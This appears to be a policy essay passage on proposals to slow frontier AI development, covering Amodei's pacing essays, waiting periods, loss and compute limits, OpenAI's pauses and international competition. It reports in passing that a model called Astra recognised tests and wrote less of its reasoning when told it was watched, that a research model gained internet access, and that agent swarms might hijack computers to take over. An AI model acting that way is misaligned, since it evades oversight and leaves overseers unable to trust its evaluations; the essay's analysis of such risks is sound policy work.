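Narayanan also relied on continuity because without it, he said, the case for costly precautions would have the same structure as the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow without warning. He wanted people who ask for intervention to propose something measurable in the real world. This demand is fair and easier to meet than the alien comparison suggests, because a company knows when it is about to start a large training run and can let others observe it. Cotra and Narayanan both supported requiring companies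 to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

### Proposals to set the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group could attempt. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months.

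He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Evaluators inside a company can see models that the public can't and check whether staff run the tests they promise.

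Amodei did not always favour delay. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Studying them to learn about aligning later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Present models misbehave in revealing ways, so he believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good operations and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not think this will remain true.

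The second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November. It outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a limit on the pace of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the assessments would take place whenever a company started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release. This would address much of Cotra's worry about hidden models.

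Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop further frontier models, except for work on safety. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems.

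A waiting period limits how often AI can help build its successor. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last, and a company might take fewer, larger steps to wait less often.

The words "much more capable" could have the opposite effect. A company could avoid waiting by building a chain of models that each improve a little. This would help testing if someone tested every model. Otherwise, a dozen small improvements could add up to a large one, as small changes to medical devices have, without any wait.

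### A limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal would limit the models themselves. In the article on loss that OpenAI published in November, he suggested that companies agree on a first level of pretraining loss and not go below it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

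A limit based on pretraining loss would work better than a limit on compute if someone discovered a more efficient way to pretrain, because the new method would lower the loss, and so count against the limit, even if it used no extra compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Companies can also forecast loss from smaller runs, so they could often tell before a large run whether it would break the limit.

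A limit on loss would miss gains like o1's, as Pachocki acknowledges. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed his openness and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models only through later training, so the rule might encourage the kind of progress that loss doesn't measure.

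Nobody has said how far apart the limits should be, and evenly spaced ones could be misleading. Suppose unpredictable text puts a floor of 0.50 under the loss, and companies set limits at 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. The loss that training could still remove would be 0.20 at the first limit, then 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each step lowers the loss by 0.05, but the steps remove 25%, 33% and 50% of what is left. If capability depends on that remainder, each step is larger than the one before. The real floor is unknown, so companies would have to check the size of each step by other means.

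Amodei would rather limit capability directly. Under his proposal, as Diario TI describes it, regulators would block the training or use of models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no figures. This rule would cover gains from any method, including reinforcement learning, but a company has to train a model, at least in part, before anyone can measure what it can do. Loss is a poorer measure of danger but is available earlier, so a company could use a forecast of loss to decide when to begin testing, and capability tests to decide whether to continue.

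A third approach would limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define this work so that companies could not easily evade the limit. When in doubt, they would count an activity as improving capabilities, since wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI. They leave room for safety research, so companies could still use their remaining chips to study the models they have.

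Their definition treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for present methods because they need enormous amounts. But Byrnes expects a kind of algorithm that might need only one gaming chip. If a small group found it, the limit would slow every large company but would not slow the project most likely to produce a jump. None of the other proposals would do much about such a project either, since it might be too small for a regulator to notice.

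### Stopping is possible

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that a central system can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

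So a leading company can pause briefly, even in the middle of a race. Both pauses were brief and voluntary, and OpenAI decided when to start again. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, or stop after finding a danger it didn't know how to fix.

The case of OpenAI's model Astra is less encouraging. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* recounts that OpenAI found the model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers reported that they could not tell whether Astra was safe. The pause had given them time to test, but OpenAI released the model without the tests having shown it was safe.

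Extra time is also of limited use if models recognise the tests. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models especially prone to reasoning about how a test worked obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in practice, so the results were still useful for comparing models. Small steps help because comparing a model with the previous one is more informative when the two are similar.

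### Competition

A company that waits while its rivals continue may lose customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours argues that this keeps each company from slowing down first, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause keeps a careful company from falling behind without making anyone safer, but it also lets the least careful competitor lower the standard for everyone.

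Anthropic has weakened its promises too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. According to Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance of safety, and a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei disputed parts of the list and pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying the release of Mythos.

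In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei has himself moved in this direction. In his second essay, he accepts that self-regulation is insufficient, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public, and he asks for binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines. Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Representative Greg Casar told his followers that people must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

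Governments compete as well. After the first essay, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the proposal wasn't going to happen. That was too pessimistic about at least one part. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments for the industry, backed steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Agreements to limit progress are harder to arrange, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

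The fear of losing to China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. They copy successful techniques and train on the outputs of American models, so they would lose some of that help if American companies slowed down. On these estimates, if the United States limited compute or automated research, it would give up part of its lead but probably not all of it. The estimates depend on guesses about how much the help is worth, and a Chinese company that discovered a new method would need less of it.

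ChinaTalk also considers having American companies wait longer before releasing finished models. This would shrink the American lead only a little, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, and American regulation seems to be heading that way. But delaying releases would not slow progress inside the companies. If a company kept each model for an extra six months while its staff used it to build the next, outside researchers would be testing a system that the company had already surpassed.
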